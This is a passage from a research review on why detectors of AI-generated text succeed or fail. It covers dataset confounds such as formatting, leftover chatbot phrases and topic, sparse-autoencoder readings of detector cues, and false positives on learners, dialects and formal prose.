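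Another of their experiments separates the effect of topic from the effect of the LLM that wrote the text. They trained a RoBERTa detector on the same political posts, with length controlled, and it scored 0.967 on new texts of the same kind. The score dropped to 0.536 on political posts by newer LLMs such as Llama-2 and ChatGPT, and to 0.514 on posts by these LLMs about other subjects, including anime, football and personal finance. Nearly all the drop came with the change of LLM, but that left the score so close to guessing that a change of topic could hardly have lowered it much further.

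The study's main method borrows from authorship research. The researchers trained a model on Reddit comments by five million people so that it gives similar representations to comments by the same person. They also tested alternatives, including CISR, which controls topic more directly by training on pairs in which one person writes about different subjects and pairs in which different people write about similar ones. When comparing ten short texts from an LLM with ten others, the Reddit model scored 0.958, CISR 0.933, and a model that represents meaning 0.716. The Reddit model and CISR had not trained on any machine text, so they could not have learned which topics LLMs write about in a particular dataset.

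### When detectors move to another collection

Two 2026 studies examined why detectors fail on collections they weren't trained on. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* trained classifiers on 30 countable features, such as vocabulary size and sentence length, from two competition datasets, PAN and COLING. The human texts in PAN are largely fiction and texts whose authors were asked to disguise their style. COLING is broader, with peer reviews, student essays, news and scientific papers. When trained on PAN, XGBoost, a classifier made of many decision trees, had an F1 of 0.969 on PAN but 0.672 on COLING. Classifiers trained on COLING did about as well on PAN as on COLING, and logistic regression did better on PAN (0.828, against 0.755 on COLING).

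The researchers used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features behind it, to find which features the classifiers relied on. For PAN, the variety of parts of speech mattered most. For COLING, the top features were the number of paragraphs and how much a text shrinks when compressed. The best-scoring COLING classifier treated single-paragraph texts as machine-written. Among the texts it classified correctly, the median was one paragraph for machine texts and 17 for human texts. The human texts it wrongly flagged also had a median of one paragraph.

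That is a difference in formatting, much like the stray spaces in HC3, and it led to many false positives. The classifier flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts in the COLING test, a false positive rate of 74%. Its F1 was still about 0.81 because 63% of the test texts were machine-written. Labelling every text as machine-written would give an F1 of 0.77, and none of the classifiers trained on PAN reached 0.77 on COLING.

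Length also played a part. The human texts that the classifier wrongly flagged averaged 221 words, and those it recognised averaged 421. Short texts give noisier feature counts and tend to have fewer paragraphs, so the two effects are hard to separate. On student essays from Ghostbuster, which are in neither dataset, the best PAN classifier had an F1 of 0.761 and the best COLING classifier 0.908. Combining four classifiers trained on PAN raised the PAN F1 to 0.941, so the countable features evidently contained more transferable information than the single classifier used.

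The training set also affected which LLM's texts were harder to detect. The best classifier trained on PAN missed 23% of GPT-5.2's texts and 0.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's, while the best one trained on COLING missed 3% and 18%, respectively.

*Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* removed several of these cues in advance. It paired each machine text with a human text on the same topic and of roughly the same length, and it deleted headings, bullet points and stock openings such as "Certainly!". The detectors were still nearly perfect on text like their training data and much worse on other text. One trained on scientific abstracts was only 57% accurate on news, while those trained on product reviews or on questions and answers did better. So matching topics within a training set doesn't ensure that a detector will work in another register.

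To look for a cause, the researchers measured 80 linguistic features. For each one, they subtracted the gap between human and machine texts in the test data from the same gap in the training data, then checked whether the result correlated with accuracy. When the kind of text changed between training and testing, the strongest correlations were about 0.3, for passive voice, which would account for only about 9% of the variation in accuracy. No feature remained significant after correction for the number of tests. When only the LLM changed, at least 15 features remained significant, including past tense and the pronoun *it*.

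The researchers suggest that many small differences between kinds of text add up, so that no single feature stands out. Their method may also have hidden some effects, because the shifts can be positive or negative. If abstracts have a gap of 3 in passives and news has a gap of 1, the shift is +2 for a detector trained on abstracts and tested on news, and −2 for one trained on news and tested on abstracts. If accuracy fell equally in both directions, the two cases would cancel out, giving a correlation of zero however much the passives mattered.

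## Reading the features detectors use: fiction, abstracts and peer reviews

Comparing average feature rates between collections may not show which features a particular detector relies on. Some researchers therefore start from a trained detector and examine its features one by one. This is easy with a detector that counts words but much harder with a neural network.

### Christie, Sayers and GPT-4.1

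*Interpretable Text Classification Applied to the Detection of LLM-generated Creative Writing* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) compares passages from classic detective novels with LLM rewrites of them. The researchers cut six novels by Agatha Christie and six by Dorothy L. Sayers into 8,068 passages of about 100 words. They then prompted GPT-4.1 to act as a crime novelist and rewrite each passage with the same key details and about the same length, but a different structure. The rewrites kept the characters' names, so the two halves of the dataset match closely in subject.

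Five simple classifiers that used only counts of single words and punctuation marks reached accuracies between 93.1% and 98.1%. Stray symbols are unlikely to explain this, because deleting all punctuation and capital letters made no discernible difference to their accuracy. People did far worse. Each of 119 readers saw five pairs of passages, and together they picked out GPT-4.1's version in 297 of 595 cases (49.9%). But the readers had 90 seconds per pair and no practice, while the classifiers had trained on about 11,300 labelled passages.

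The most accurate classifier was linear. Like logistic regression, it adds up a weight for each word. Negative weights point to a human author and positive weights to the LLM. In one test passage, Sir James *said* that a trick was "very simple", while in GPT-4.1's version he *remarked* that the plan was clever. If *said* had a weight of −0.4, *very* −0.3 and *remarked* +0.5, these words would add −0.7 to the original's score and +0.5 to the rewrite's.

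The classifier has 30,302 such weights, so Suvanto and colleagues examined only words that were both common and lopsided. A word had to occur at least 100 times per million words in one half of the dataset, and its ratio

R = higher rate / (human rate + LLM rate)

had to be at least 0.75, which means that one side used it at least three times as often as the other. They sorted the 190 words that qualified by hand, using the paired passages to see what each word had replaced. Some words fit more than one category.

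| Difference | Novel | GPT-4.1 | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs other than verbs of speech | *thought* | *assumed* | 50 |
| Adverbs and adjectives | *beautiful* | *exquisite* | 50 |
| Nouns | *body* | *corpse* | 33 |
| Conversational and other words | *somebody* | *someone* | 28 |
| Verbs of speech | *said* | *replied* | 17 |
| Grammar | *I am going to* | *I intend to* | 14 |
| Prepositions | *to* | *toward* | 5 |
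| Dated spelling | *to-day* | *today* | 4 |
| British or American English | *realise* | *realize* | 4 |
| French | *mon ami* | *my friend* | 2 |
| Colloquial short forms | *'em* | *them* | 1 |

None of these categories reflects a difference in subject matter. Even the nouns, which are content words, are mostly alternative names for the same thing. The matching therefore worked, and nearly everything the classifier uses is style, but some of that style may not be evidence of authorship.

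The spellings are dated because the novels appeared in the 1920s and 1930s. The verb *exited* never occurs in the human training passages but occurs 61 times in GPT-4.1's, and it was rare in English books before about 1960. A person writing a detective novel today might well use it. The spelling *realise* reflects the novelists' nationality, and the French phrases reflect their characters. Few of the 190 words fall into these categories, but Suvanto and colleagues expect such words to be more common among the thousands they did not examine.

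The synonyms are a bigger problem. GPT-4.1 favoured 14 of the 17 verbs of speech, while the novelists mostly made do with *said*. The researchers also measured the variety of words in each half by its entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where *p* is the share of the text that each word makes up. Entropy was 8.88 bits for the novels and 9.16 for the rewrites. Since 2 to the power of H gives the number of equally common words that would produce the same variety, this corresponds to about 470 words against 574, or 22% more for GPT-4.1. But a model that has to make a passage look different can hardly avoid synonyms, as the researchers acknowledge. Their preliminary experiments suggest that text from an outline or a continuation is still easy to detect, though not whether the same words would give it away.

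The grammatical differences are less likely to come from the prompt. GPT-4.1 used more participles and nominalizations than the novelists did, and it used *because* less often. GPT-4o differed from people in the same way in HAP-E, where it only had to continue the texts.

The classifier doesn't depend on a handful of words. When the researchers set the weights of 100 common, influential words to zero, accuracy fell only to about 88%, and retraining might have recovered some of the loss by giving other words more weight. However, the test passages came from the same twelve novels as the training passages, so the classifier could have learned the habits of Christie and Sayers rather than those of human novelists in general. Only a test on another author would show which it learned.

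### Leftover phrases in DetectRL

The prompt for the detective stories told GPT-4.1 to return only the new passage. Without such an instruction, or when a model ignores it, the model's remarks to the user can end up in the dataset. Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, found such remarks in DetectRL, a popular detection benchmark with 14,000 texts from each of four LLMs, including scientific abstracts, news, stories and Yelp reviews.

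Dingfelder and Riess first read a sample of the texts, then wrote search patterns for the traces they noticed. The table counts each text once, under the first pattern it matched.

| Trace | ChatGPT | Claude-instant | PaLM | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening announcement, such as "Sure! Here is" | 8 | 13,261 | 1,585 | 1,352 |
| Refusal, such as "I apologize, upon further reflection" | 6 | 448 | 1,703 | 27 |
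| Words repeated from the instructions | 9 | 79 | 38 | 520 |
| Words naming the task, such as "abstract" | 264 | 8 | 457 | 91 |
| Labels marking turns in a chat | 0 | 0 | 469 | 0 |
| Share of the model's texts | 2% | 98.5% | 30% | 14% |

Some task-word matches are false positives, since a news story can legitimately contain the word "article". This hardly affects Claude's figure, which comes almost entirely from the opening announcements.

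Refusals also distort a benchmark, because they contain nothing that a person would submit, whereas an abstract that begins with "Here is" still contains an abstract. PaLM refused 396 of 700 story requests that included human examples, possibly because it classified some of the examples as harmful. Recognising these refusals raises a detector's score without showing that it can detect LLM-written stories.

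To clean the data, Dingfelder and Riess deleted all refusals. For the other traces, they removed the text from the start of the match to the next colon or the end of the sentence. This could remove too little or too much, so they added two checks. To find leftover traces, they trained a RoBERTa detector on the original data and flagged cleaned texts that it still rated as very likely to be machine-written. To find texts they had cut too far, they looked for very short ones and for large differences in length from the matching human text. GPT-4.1 mini then cleaned the flagged texts again, with instructions to change only the traces. Nobody read all of the more than 50,000 texts afterwards, so some traces may remain.

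Cleaning the training texts changed which cues the detector used. The researchers used SHAP to find the most influential words in one abstract, which began "Here is a 10 sentence abstract". When the detector was trained on Claude's original texts, words from this announcement were among the ten most influential tokens. When it was trained on the cleaned texts, influence was spread over more tokens, and each mattered less. This was only one abstract, but the announcement appeared in 95% of Claude's original texts, so a detector trained on them would likely learn it as a cue.

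Dingfelder and Riess trained one detector on Claude's original abstracts and another on the cleaned ones, then tested both on other kinds of text and on text from other LLMs. The detector trained on cleaned abstracts did no better.

| Training abstracts | AUROC, original test texts | AUROC, cleaned test texts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.878 | 0.878 |
| Cleaned | 0.846 | 0.854 |

The researchers conclude that the traces did not harm the detector's ability to generalise. The detector trained on the original abstracts must also have learned cues other than the announcements, because most texts by the other LLMs don't contain announcements. Similarly, deleting ChatGPT's indicating words barely changed the HC3 detectors' scores on full answers.

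These figures do not show how much the traces inflated scores on DetectRL itself, where the same phrases occur in training and test texts. A detector trained on Claude's original texts was 99.9% accurate on test texts of the same kind, but Dingfelder and Riess give no comparable figure for the cleaned texts. They leave rerunning the benchmark to future work.

### Eighteen datasets, all with faults

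DetectRL is not an isolated case, judging by a survey in which Gritsai and colleagues compared trained detectors with Binoculars. They examined 18 datasets, counting language versions separately, and concluded that every one failed at least one of their quality tests. But these tests measure something slightly different from a confound.

Two of the tests modify the texts. In one, the researchers replaced about 70% of the words with synonyms. In the other, they shuffled 70% of the sentences. A language model turned each text into a list of numbers before and after the change, and the distance between the two lists showed how far the text had moved. For synonyms, the score was

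Δ = log(average shift of human texts / average shift of machine texts)

A score of zero means both halves moved equally far, which the researchers take as a sign of good data. HC3 scored 0.264, one of the highest values. MGTBench scored only 0.031 and also did well on the shuffling test, although its texts are unequal in length. A dataset can therefore do well on both tests despite having an obvious shortcut.

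The third test uses a text's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which a model's representations of its tokens vary. Gritsai and colleagues compared the distributions of this measure in human and machine texts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, whose value depends on which distribution comes first:

score = |D(human, machine) − D(machine, human)|

They treat a low score as a sign that the two halves are alike. However, the score is also zero whenever the two divergences are equal, even if both are large. In OUTFOX, a collection of student essays, the average dimension was 8.96 for human texts and 11.48 for machine texts, a gap of about two standard deviations, yet the score was only 0.025. In Ghostbuster the averages were almost identical, at 9.84 and 9.76, but the score was higher, at 0.053. This comparison is rough because the averages come from whole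 texts and the scores from shorter windows within them, but it also suggests that the score can be low when the two halves differ.

All three tests also count any difference between human and machine texts as a fault. If LLMs write differently from people, even a perfectly collected dataset would fail. Gritsai and colleagues don't set a pass mark, so their conclusion shows that the human and machine texts in every dataset differed on at least one measure. It can't show which of those differences came from data collection.

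### Translating a neural detector into words

Search patterns find only the traces someone has thought of. Dugan and colleagues, whose counts of *seem* and *potential* in peer reviews were discussed with the hedges, developed a way to list a neural detector's cues without deciding in advance what to look for. They first fine-tuned a copy of Gemma-2-2B, an open LLM from Google, to detect machine text.

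Each layer of such a model represents a token as a list of activations. Single activations are hard to interpret because one often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that translates the list into a much longer one in which nearly all entries are zero. Its training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries' sizes)

where *x* is the original list of activations and *x̂* is the version rebuilt from the longer list. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second discourages the network from using many entries at once. As a result, each entry, called a feature, tends to stand for one recognisable thing, such as the word *thorough*. The researchers used 16,384 features for each of four layers.

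There were too many features to describe by hand, so the researchers used an LLM, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For each feature, it received ten snippets that activated the feature to different degrees, with the responsible words highlighted, and wrote a description of at most 20 words. To test the description, the researchers gave the same LLM 50 other snippets and had it predict, from the description alone, how strongly each would activate the feature. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual activations, where 1 is perfect. They discarded features that scored below a threshold, such as 0.7 or 0.85.

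The final detector is a logistic regression on the remaining features, trained so that most weights are exactly zero. With the 0.85 threshold, an average of about 34 features contributed to the GPT-4o detector's classification of a peer review, few enough for a person to read through.

### Why the peer reviews were so easy

Peer reviews were almost trivially easy to classify. Every trained detector had an AUROC that rounded to 1.00 and an F1 score between 99.4% and 100%, even a logistic regression on about 930 countable features such as punctuation, parts of speech and transition words. Dugan and colleagues suspected a confound and looked at the features behind the classifications. The table gives some of the strongest features, with the number of reviews in which each was active.

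| Machine reviews by | Described pattern | Human reviews | Machine reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Colon after a bold section heading | 11 | 54,293 |
| GPT-4o | Decisions or feedback such as "acceptance" and "reject" | 229 | 96,612 |
| GPT-4o | Questions asking for more detail | 1,400 | 79,922 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Numbered items in parentheses, in the questions section | 21 | 27,425 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Opening square bracket in a list | 7 | 22,541 |
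| Llama 3.1 70B | The word *thorough* | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *See*, directing the reader elsewhere | 42,744 | 755 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Closing parenthesis followed by a full stop | 45,779 | 30 |

On average, the heading feature raised the log-odds of a machine author by 0.67, which roughly doubles the odds. This effect can't come from the way the researchers prepared the texts. They turned the field names on the conferences' forms, such as "Questions", into bold headings in both the human and the machine reviews, but they added no colons, so the colons must have been in the reviews already.

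Two explanations remain. GPT-4o may tend to write headings with colons wherever it can. Or the difference may come from the review form, since a person typing into a box marked "Questions" has no reason to add a heading, while a model writing a whole review at once does. The same doubt applies to the feature for acceptance and rejection, because reviewers usually enter their recommendation separately. Human reviewers who wrote the whole review in one plain text box might produce both patterns.

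As with the hedges, some of the descriptions look too broad. Models often end a sentence with an example in parentheses, so a count of only 30 machine reviews with a closing parenthesis before a full stop seems implausibly low.

Confounds may not explain all of the near-perfect scores. ReMoDetect, a detector not trained on these reviews, reached an F1 of 98.4% on GPT-4o's reviews and 99.0% on Llama's. It can't have learned the peculiarities of this dataset, although headings and lists could still have influenced its scores.

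### Topical cues in the untuned model

Dugan and colleagues also built detectors from the original Gemma's features, before any fine-tuning for detection. These detectors used topical cues on the COLING competition data, which include texts from 41 LLMs, but not on the peer reviews. The strongest signs of a machine author included code brackets, HTML attributes, software licence notices and web development vocabulary. Signs of a human author included Chinese punctuation, mentions of the website TV Tropes and comments on restaurant service. These cues reflect a text's source more than its author, and the researchers suspect that such detectors rely more on subject matter and source than fine-tuned ones do.

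Some of the cues come from data processing. A placeholder that replaced web addresses counted as a sign of human writing. When the autoencoder was trained further on the COLING texts, the strongest feature indicating machine text responded to phrases such as "As an AI language model", the same kind of leftover that Dingfelder and Riess found in DetectRL.

A detector that relies on such cues should do badly on new collections, but the results were mixed. The table shows F1 scores in percent. The three autoencoder versions use only features with description scores above 0.7.

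| Detector | COLING, familiar texts | COLING, final test | *RAID* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Features of fine-tuned Gemma | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |
| Features of untuned Gemma | 89.4 | 80.9 | 89.8 |
| Same, with further training of the autoencoder | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |

The detectors built on the untuned model were worst on familiar texts but best on the final COLING test, which uses different data. Dugan and colleagues favour the explanation that fine-tuning makes a model concentrate on the details of its training collection, while the untuned model represents general differences between human and machine text, but they did not test it. They also note that arXiv, Wikipedia and question-and-answer sites appear in both training and test collections, so cues about the source may also have helped on texts that were supposed to be new.

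### When is a cue spurious?

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should use formatting. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested sparse autoencoders on 113 classification tasks and found no consistent advantage over simpler methods. On one task, separating human text from ChatGPT's, a single feature reached an AUROC of 0.82, although it responded mostly to full stops and other punctuation. Its automatic description, "statistical or numerical data and measurements", did not mention punctuation.

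The explanation was that ChatGPT's texts tended to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. The classifiers used the model's activations only at the final token, so this small difference had a large effect. A plain logistic regression also responded most to punctuation, so the researchers could have found the fault without an autoencoder. They call the cue spurious because it is unrelated to what the texts are about.

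According to Dugan and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues recommended removing all formatting features. The passage about ChatGPT covers only one cue in one dataset. Its reasoning could extend to all formatting, but it would then also exclude style words such as *moreover*. Those words have nothing to do with a text's subject either, yet they are exactly what a detector of authorship should use.

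Dugan and colleagues would keep a formatting quirk if LLMs show it consistently across contexts, and would let the people who run a detector decide case by case. Both they and Dingfelder and Riess would presumably drop the final space, which probably came from collecting the texts. The colon after a heading is harder to judge because the model did write it, but it might disappear if people and models filled in the same form. The stakes also depend on how the detector is used, since it could lead to a false accusation against a person who likes tidy headings. In both studies, detectors' verdicts shifted when the researchers added or removed such cues.

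It is easier to test whether a quirk holds across models than whether it is spurious. Headings with colons stood out as formatting cues for GPT-4o, while numbered items and square brackets stood out for Llama. When Dugan and colleagues trained detectors on Llama's reviews and tested them on GPT-4o's, the AUROC of the detector built on a fine-tuned Gemma fell from 1.00 to 0.94. On the hardest of the five models, it was only 0.83. The detector built on the untuned Gemma never fell below 0.98. At least some of the cues that made Llama's reviews easy to spot were therefore specific to Llama, but much of what the untuned model represents was common to all five.

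## Changing the task or the writer while authorship stays fixed

A detector that measures authorship should classify a model's article the same way whether the brief was loose or strict, and a language learner's essay the same way as a native speaker's. Researchers can test this by keeping the type of author (human or model) fixed, changing the task or the writer, and checking whether the score changes.

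### Same model, same task, different brief

For *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, the independent researcher Stanislav Kirichenko built a corpus of 1,882 Russian documents, 1,079 of them machine-written. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nemotron 3 Ultra each received 45 tasks, 15 each for analysis, commercial copy and SEO pages (web pages written to rank highly in search engines). Every task came in three versions: a neutral brief, a strict editorial brief, and a brief that told the model to avoid typical features of machine text. Each model wrote two texts per version, for an expected total of 1,080 across the four models, but one text is missing.

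Kirichenko scored how machine-like each text was in four ways:

- The style index is a weighted sum of countable features on a scale from 0 to 100. Kirichenko fixed the weights before collecting any data.
- The classifier is a logistic regression that learned its own weights for 22 of these features. It outputs a probability.
- The predictability score is the natural logarithm of a text's perplexity under an open Russian language model, so a higher score means a less machine-like text.
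- The judge is an LLM that rates a text from 0 to 100 against a rubric. Its score is the median of three runs.

The main comparison covers 359 pairs of texts. The two texts in each pair are by the same model on the same task, but one was written to the neutral brief and the other to the brief about avoiding machine features. The classifier's figures cover only 120 pairs, all SEO pages.

| Scoring method | Change from neutral to "avoid machine features" (95% interval) | Direction | Change from neutral to strict brief (95% interval) | Direction |
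|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style index | −1.77 (−2.66 to −0.88) | less machine-like | +3.28 (2.02 to 4.61) | more machine-like |
| Classifier | −0.094 (−0.147 to −0.046) | less machine-like | +0.052 (0.033 to 0.074) | more machine-like |
| Predictability score | +0.114 (0.096 to 0.131) | less machine-like | +0.013 (−0.007 to 0.030) | no clear change |
| Judge | +0.52 (0.18 to 0.86) | more machine-like | +0.51 (0.02 to 1.05) | not significant after correction |

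On the main contrast, three methods moved in one direction and the judge in the other. The changes are small, though. The index moved by less than two points out of 100, and the predictability score implies a perplexity only about 12% higher. The judge is also imprecise. Its three runs on the same text spanned almost five points on average, and 86% of its scores fell on two values.

Formatting explains part of the disagreement. Because the index is a sum, Kirichenko could split its change exactly into −3.44 points from the formatting features and +1.67 from all the others. Without the formatting features, the index rose by 2.03 points, and a classifier trained without them showed no clear change. The judge received only the running prose, without headings or lists, so its result matches the part of the index that measures wording. But the predictability score also covered only the prose and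 still moved the other way.

With the strict brief, the formatting features raised the index by 4.67 points and the other features lowered it by 1.39. A person who followed an editor's instructions about headings and sections might also score higher, but this is a guess because Kirichenko had no people write to the briefs.

The instruction to avoid machine features reduced detection more than the small average changes suggest. For each brief, Kirichenko trained a classifier without that brief's texts and then tested it on them. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 98.6% of the machine texts from the neutral brief and all those from the strict brief, but only 65% of those from the brief to avoid machine features. Some effect was to be expected, since that instruction is close to an instruction to evade detection.

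Unlike CoAT, an earlier Russian corpus that Kirichenko discusses, this design does not change the model along with the task. Detectors recognised CoAT's freely generated texts with an accuracy of 0.99 but its machine translations with only 0.62, and either the model or the task could have caused the gap.

### A source name that beats 22 features

Kirichenko's own corpus has a severe confound for comparing human with machine texts, because no source supplied both. The 803 human texts come from websites, journals and archives, and the machine texts come from the four models. To measure the confound's effect, Kirichenko trained a baseline that received only the name of each text's source. The table gives medians over 18 ways of holding out part of the corpus, such as one topic, genre or model. AUROC is available for only 13 of them, because the other five test sets contain no machine texts.

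| What the classifier received | Median AUROC | Median false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Source name only | 1.000 | 100% |
| 22 features of the text | 0.997 | 3.8% |
| Four formatting features | 0.978 | 1.2% |
| Genre only | 0.667 | 100% |
| Length only | 0.436 | 63% |

As in *MAGE*'s out-of-domain test, the scores still generally ranked LLM texts above human ones, but the cut-off no longer separated them. The human test texts probably came from sources that were new to the baseline, so it gave them all the same default score, which was below the scores of texts from known models but above the cut-off. This would also explain why the AUROC fell to 0.5 in the worst split, where presumably both the human and the LLM sources were new.

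The 22-feature classifier never received the source names, but its features can carry traces of the sources. Kirichenko repeated some of the sentences in 60 documents, making them about a quarter longer, then ran them through classifiers from the different splits. Of 464 verdicts, 109 changed, all from machine to human. Cutting the documents by about a quarter changed only four. One of the 22 features measures how much the similarity between neighbouring sentences varies, and two identical sentences in a row raise it sharply. The classifiers had learned to treat high values as a sign of a human author.

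Kirichenko blames the way the corpus was collected, since heavy sentence repetition occurred only in human documents, often because of errors in extracting their text. But only 17 of the 803 human documents still had this fault after cleaning, which seems too few to teach the classifiers such a strong association. In an earlier version with 97 such documents, the classifier flagged 49.5% of them as machine-written, compared with 11.6% of the other human documents. So the repetition, or something else about those documents, pushed the verdicts the opposite way, toward machine authorship. The feature may also reflect a real difference between the human and machine texts.

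Kirichenko flipped the verdict on one Nemotron text by removing its bold marks, without changing a word. The text's 14,485 characters stayed the same, but the number of bold passages fell from 76 to zero. The software that prepared the texts treats lines in bold as headings and separates them from the prose. Without the marks, some of these lines counted as prose, which changed the features calculated from it. The estimated probability of a machine author fell from at least 0.97 to at most 0.23 in all six classifiers that could be applied to the text. This was an extreme case, but across the 60 documents, the same change flipped an average of 2.3% of the verdicts per document.

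### Formal and translated prose

The classifier's false positive rate also varied with the kind of human text.

| Human test texts | Median false positive rate | Highest in any split |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific articles (167) | 6.6% | 52.1% |
| Translations (73) | 3.4% | 12.3% |
| News (152) | 1.3% | 6.6% |
| All human test texts | 3.8% | 31.0% |

The rates for all these groups peaked in the split that held out SEO pages. Kirichenko always kept science, news and translations out of training, so the only human training texts were SEO pages and free authorial prose. Without the SEO pages, the classifier trained on 180 human pieces of free prose and on machine-written analysis and commercial copy. It could separate these by register alone, which would explain why it called half of the scientific articles machine-written. More generally, formal writers are at risk of being misclassified when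 a detector's human examples are informal.

The translations did no worse than the average, but they all come from one source. All the texts marked as formal are scientific articles, so the data can't show whether the register or the genre raised their rate. Kirichenko had also planned to compare human texts by how strictly their publishers regulated them, but each level of strictness contained only one genre. The evidence on the task's effect therefore comes only from machine texts.

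The study has other limitations. The corpus covers one language and four models. Kirichenko developed the style index, contributed six of the human documents, and specified the other three scoring methods after seeing the index's result but before running them. None of the four scoring methods is a commercial detector, so the error rates are weak evidence of how products in use perform.

### Learners writing on set topics

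The best-known evidence that detectors treat human writers differently dates from 2023. According to *Who Wrote This?* (2026), Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native English speakers wrote for the TOEFL exam. The detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91, and all seven flagged 18. After an LLM revised the essays, the average fell to 11.6%. The writers and topics were the same, so the wording must have caused most of the original errors.

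The comparison with native speakers is weaker because the two groups differed in age, task and source as well as in native language. According to Tech & Learning's *AI Detectors Discriminate Against Non-Native Speakers, Says Stanford Research*, the TOEFL essays came from a Chinese forum, while the other group was 88 essays by American eighth-graders from a separate collection.

ICNALE, a corpus of essays by Asian learners of English, removes several of these differences because everyone wrote on the same two topics: whether restaurants should ban smoking, and whether part-time jobs are important for students. Li and Wan (2025), in *Who Writes What*, used 5,138 essays by 2,569 people, 73 of them native speakers. They had 12 open LLMs write a counterpart to each essay while imitating a writer with the same sex, field of study, proficiency and language background. They then ran existing detectors,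 without retraining them, on all the texts.

To separate the effects of the four attributes, Li and Wan fitted a regression for each of the ten detectors in the analysis and tested how much worse it predicted accuracy without each attribute. Proficiency had a significant effect for all ten detectors, language environment (whether English is a native, second or foreign language where the writer lives) for nine, field of study for five and sex for none.

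Unexpectedly, Binoculars and GLTR were both more accurate for writers in foreign-language settings than for native speakers. Binoculars had an adjusted accuracy of 94.8% for writers in foreign-language settings, 93.4% for those in second-language settings and 89.8% for native speakers. GLTR fell from 83.7% for the foreign-language group to 71.8% for native speakers. But these figures pool each human essay with 12 machine essays, so a detector that labelled every essay as machine-written would still be right 92.3% of the time. The differences may therefore mostly reflect how easily the detectors recognise LLMs that imitate learners, and they don't show that native speakers were at greater risk of a false accusation.

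The effects of proficiency and environment also overlap, because the 73 native speakers are a separate category in both. Among the learners, Binoculars varied by less than one percentage point across proficiency levels, but a RoBERTa-based detector of GPT-2 text fell from 64.9% at the lowest level to 56.2% at the highest.

### Students, dialects and easy texts

False positive rates measure more directly how often human writers could be wrongly accused. Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, collected 208,166 pairs of human texts and machine rewrites, grouped by attributes such as writer background, dialect and topic. They ran four openly available detectors at their default thresholds. The table shows the share of human texts that each detector wrongly flagged, calculated from the paper's reported scores.

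| Human texts | Desklib | E5-small | RADAR | ZipPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by English-language learners | 23% | 80% | 37% | 83% |
| Essays by other students | 15% | 76% | 35% | 77% |
| Blog posts, across ten topic groups | 10–15% | 49–68% | 71–78% | 2–5% |
| Political articles, across three leanings | 5–11% | 92–97% | 1% | 17–19% |

All four detectors flagged learners more often, but by only two to eight percentage points. The kind of text mattered far more. RADAR flagged 1% of the human-written political articles and at least 71% of the human-written blog posts, while the topic of a blog post changed RADAR's rate by no more than seven points. The low rates occurred because the detectors labeled nearly everything human on those texts. RADAR also missed about 95% of the machine versions of the political articles, and ZipPy missed at least 93% of the machine blog posts.

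Desklib flagged 80% of texts in African American English as LLM-written, 74% in Singaporean English and 65% in standard American English. The texts in each variety come from a different collection, which may account for some of the gap. Basu and colleagues also paired Gen Z slang with standard English sentences of the same meaning, and Desklib flagged 88% of the slang and 59% of the standard versions. This would be a cleaner test of register, but the scores they report for the machine texts imply that Desklib flagged almost all the standard sentences, rather than 59%.

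*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger set of 16 systems on student essays and found a similar pattern for English-language learners. Most biases were inconsistent across systems, but the systems were more likely to flag learners' essays, and among learners they disproportionately flagged non-White students. Pindrop, the company that ran the study, describes the effect for learners as usually small. Essays by economically disadvantaged students were less likely to be flagged, as was also the case for three of the four detectors in BAID. A general penalty on weaker or less privileged writers would not explain the results for both groups.

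Text difficulty is a possible reason for such differences. Doughman, Afzal and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text*, measured it with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is higher for easier texts:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

"The school blocked the chatbot" has five words and six syllables, so its Flesch reading ease score is about 100, which is very easy. The researchers concluded that detectors misjudge easy texts most and do well on complex ones, and they warned against using detectors on school assignments. But their classifier, a logistic regression trained on GLTR's word ranks for scientific abstracts and tested on student essays, misjudged human essays at every level of difficulty. It did miss more machine essays as the essays became easier. The easy essays were also the least like the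 abstracts, so the change of genre may have caused the errors.

A related detector made the opposite error on scientific abstracts. As sentences grew longer and names more frequent, it labeled nearly all the abstracts machine-written, including the human ones. These detectors were simple or older, and the machine texts came from ChatGPT and earlier models.

### Near-zero error rates, and on which texts

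The strongest detectors of 2026 make far fewer errors. Of Desai and colleagues' 9,687 human documents, which range from student essays to fiction, Pangram 4.1 labeled none as LLM-written and Gemini 4 Carbon labeled one. A change of genre alone evidently doesn't cause the failures that BAID found in open detectors.

A detector that makes no errors on a sample can still have a false positive rate above zero. If its true rate is *r*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent texts is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once *r* exceeds about 3/*n*. For 9,687 texts, the true rate is therefore probably below about 0.03%. The limit is much higher for a small group of writers. If 100 of the documents were by language learners, zero errors among them would still be compatible with a rate of about 3%.

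Desai and colleagues counted only English documents whose human authorship they trusted. They left out all texts in other languages because some might have been machine-translated, and they removed machine-translated web spam. This makes the labels more reliable, but the result doesn't cover Russian or other non-English prose, which Kirichenko tested.

Other measurements of the commercial detectors point the same way for English:

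- *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from *RAID*, including abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news, and neither flagged any. With only 200 texts, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.
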